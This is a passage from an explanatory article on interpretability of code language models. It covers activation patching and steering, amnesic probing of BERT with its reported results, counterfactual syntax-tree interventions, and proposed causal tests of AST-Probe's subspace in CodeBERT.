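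The prompts mattered even more than the budget. On ordinary functions from the XLCoST dataset, the gap shrank from about 1.6 to about 0.01. The scored position in those functions is seldom where a function opens, so there was usually no language to choose. The comment in the main prompts names the language, so much of the score reflects instruction following. When no language was named, 12 of the 15 combinations still favoured Python, but the effect was usually far weaker.

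Patching also failed in a few cases, where inserting values from a C# or PHP prompt made the model *more* confident in Python. This happened only where the search had found no small circuit and had kept every candidate, including late MLP blocks. Kumar and colleagues think that values these late blocks produce in the middle of one program don't fit at the start of another, even though they come from a real run, so the model falls back on the most obvious continuation.

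An earlier version of the same study used only base models and a budget of 12, and concluded that neither patching nor steering (adding a direction to the model's values) ever changed the language. In the larger study, patching made a Python prompt favour the other language in 2 of 45 combinations, and steering did so in 9, often at strengths that made the output repetitive. Someone who used this procedure to look for the parts that track open brackets or `if` statements could likewise find an effect or none, depending on the setup, so they would need to report results for several budgets and several sets of prompts.

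The choice of unit also matters, because a single neuron often responds to several ideas. Kumar et al. and Al Atiiq et al. both suggest sparse autoencoders as a next step. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single idea. If one feature were active only inside conditions, they could switch it off and see whether the model left out the colon. However, the small number of active features would not be a finding about the model, because the extra network is trained to keep that number low.

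### Erasing a property from the hidden vectors

Another unit to remove is the set of directions from which a probe can read a property. The method in *Amnesic Probing* trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden vectors, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left. For example, if the property can be read only from the second number of the vector (3, 4), the vector becomes (3, 0). The rounds continue until a classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of that achieved by always giving the most common answer.

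Any removal can hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. These are their results for BERT's last layer when the word was hidden:

| Property erased | Directions removed | Words predicted before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to the parent word | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
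| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions. When this information was removed, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT did well again once it was given each word's part of speech as extra input and its output layer was retrained, so the removal had destroyed little else that it needed.

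The experiment provides the least evidence about the property closest to a syntax tree, even though the first row shows the most dramatic effect. The vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions erased everything. Random removal did exactly the same harm, so this result is not evidence about grammar. When the word was visible, erasing the property took 738 directions, and accuracy fell to 7 per cent, against 12 per cent for random removal. This is weak evidence that the model uses the property, because so little of the vector was left.

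### Changing the tree instead of erasing it

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, replaced one syntax tree with another for sentences that can have two. For example, in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

They trained distance and depth probes on ordinary English. For each test sentence, they took BERT-large's hidden vectors at one layer and calculated how far the probe's prediction was from one of the two trees. They then adjusted the vectors in small steps to reduce this error, leaving the probe and BERT unchanged. When the error stopped falling, they fed the adjusted vectors to BERT's remaining layers and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were".

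Altering the vectors to fit the plural tree made plural verbs more likely, especially in the middle layers. A second set of sentences gave similar results. The depth probe also scored well, but altering the vectors to fit it had no consistent effect on the verb. Depth could be read from the vectors, but BERT apparently did not use it in this form. This result also serves as a control, because it shows that altering the vectors to fit a successful probe does not always change the prediction in the right way.

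Distance probes with two or three layers worked better than the linear one, which counts against the common advice to keep probes simple. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, every type of probe scored well, but none of the changes consistently affected the answers. Tucker and colleagues suspect that this model had not learned to use the syntax that the probes could find. The same may be true of some code models, since many are fine-tuned for a single task.

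### How to test AST-Probe's subspace

AST-Probe's matrix B, which picks out a small subspace of a code model's vectors, already provides what both tests need. Subtracting the part of a vector *h* that lies in the subspace takes one line:

h′ = h − BᵀBh

A researcher would remove the subspace from every token's vector at layer 5 of CodeBERT, run the remaining layers and have the model predict hidden tokens. If CodeBERT uses the subspace for grammar, its accuracy should fall much more on colons and brackets than on names. The control would be to remove 128 random directions instead. In BERT-base, removing 133 random directions lowered accuracy on visible words from 94.0 to only 92.6 per cent, so a real effect should be easy to distinguish from the control.

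Removing the subspace once may not erase all the information about the tree, because AST-Probe looks only for the best subspace of a given size. The researcher should train a new probe on the altered vectors and, if it still recovers the tree, repeat the removal. Reporting results for several subspace sizes would also be wise, given how much the budget mattered for circuits.

The second test needs code with two possible trees. A complete program has only one, so the researcher would hide a token that determines the tree. In `a + b ? c`, where `?` is a hidden operator, `*` would group `b` with `c`, while `-` would group `a` with `b`. The split heights, which encode this grouping, are (4, 3, 2, 1) for `a + b * c` and (2, 1, 3, 1) for `a + b - c`. The researcher would adjust the vectors within the subspace until AST-Probe predicts the first list, then check whether CodeBERT gives `*` and `/`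 more probability and `+` and `-` less. Adjusting the vectors towards the second list should have the opposite effect.

The adjustment should leave the hidden operator's own vector unchanged, because the model predicts the operator from that vector and the adjustment might otherwise write "multiplication" directly into it. Any effect then has to come from the other tokens through attention. Nobody appears to have published either test for AST-Probe's subspace.

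### Whether the probe or the model knows the answer

Both tests assume that the subspace is part of the model, not something the probe constructed from the programs it was trained on. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard devised a check for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a Transformer on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, then trained a probe on the model's hidden vectors to predict the robot's situation partway through a program.

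The probe succeeded, but the vectors may only have listed the commands, and the probe may have learned to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, as if the command to move forward now turned the robot instead. They worked out where the robot would be under the new rules and trained a new probe to predict this from the same vectors. If the first probe had learned to carry out the commands, the new one should have learned the new rules about as easily. It did worse, so the vectors must already have reflected the original meanings. This intervention changes the probe's task without changing the model, so it shows what the model represents but not whether the model uses it.

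The same check would also work for AST-Probe. One could invent a grammar in which `+` binds more tightly than `*`, so that `a + b * c` groups `a` with `b`, and train a second probe to predict the altered trees from CodeBERT's vectors. A probe that does its own parsing should learn either grammar. If CodeBERT's vectors already contain Python's groups, the probe should learn the real grammar more easily.
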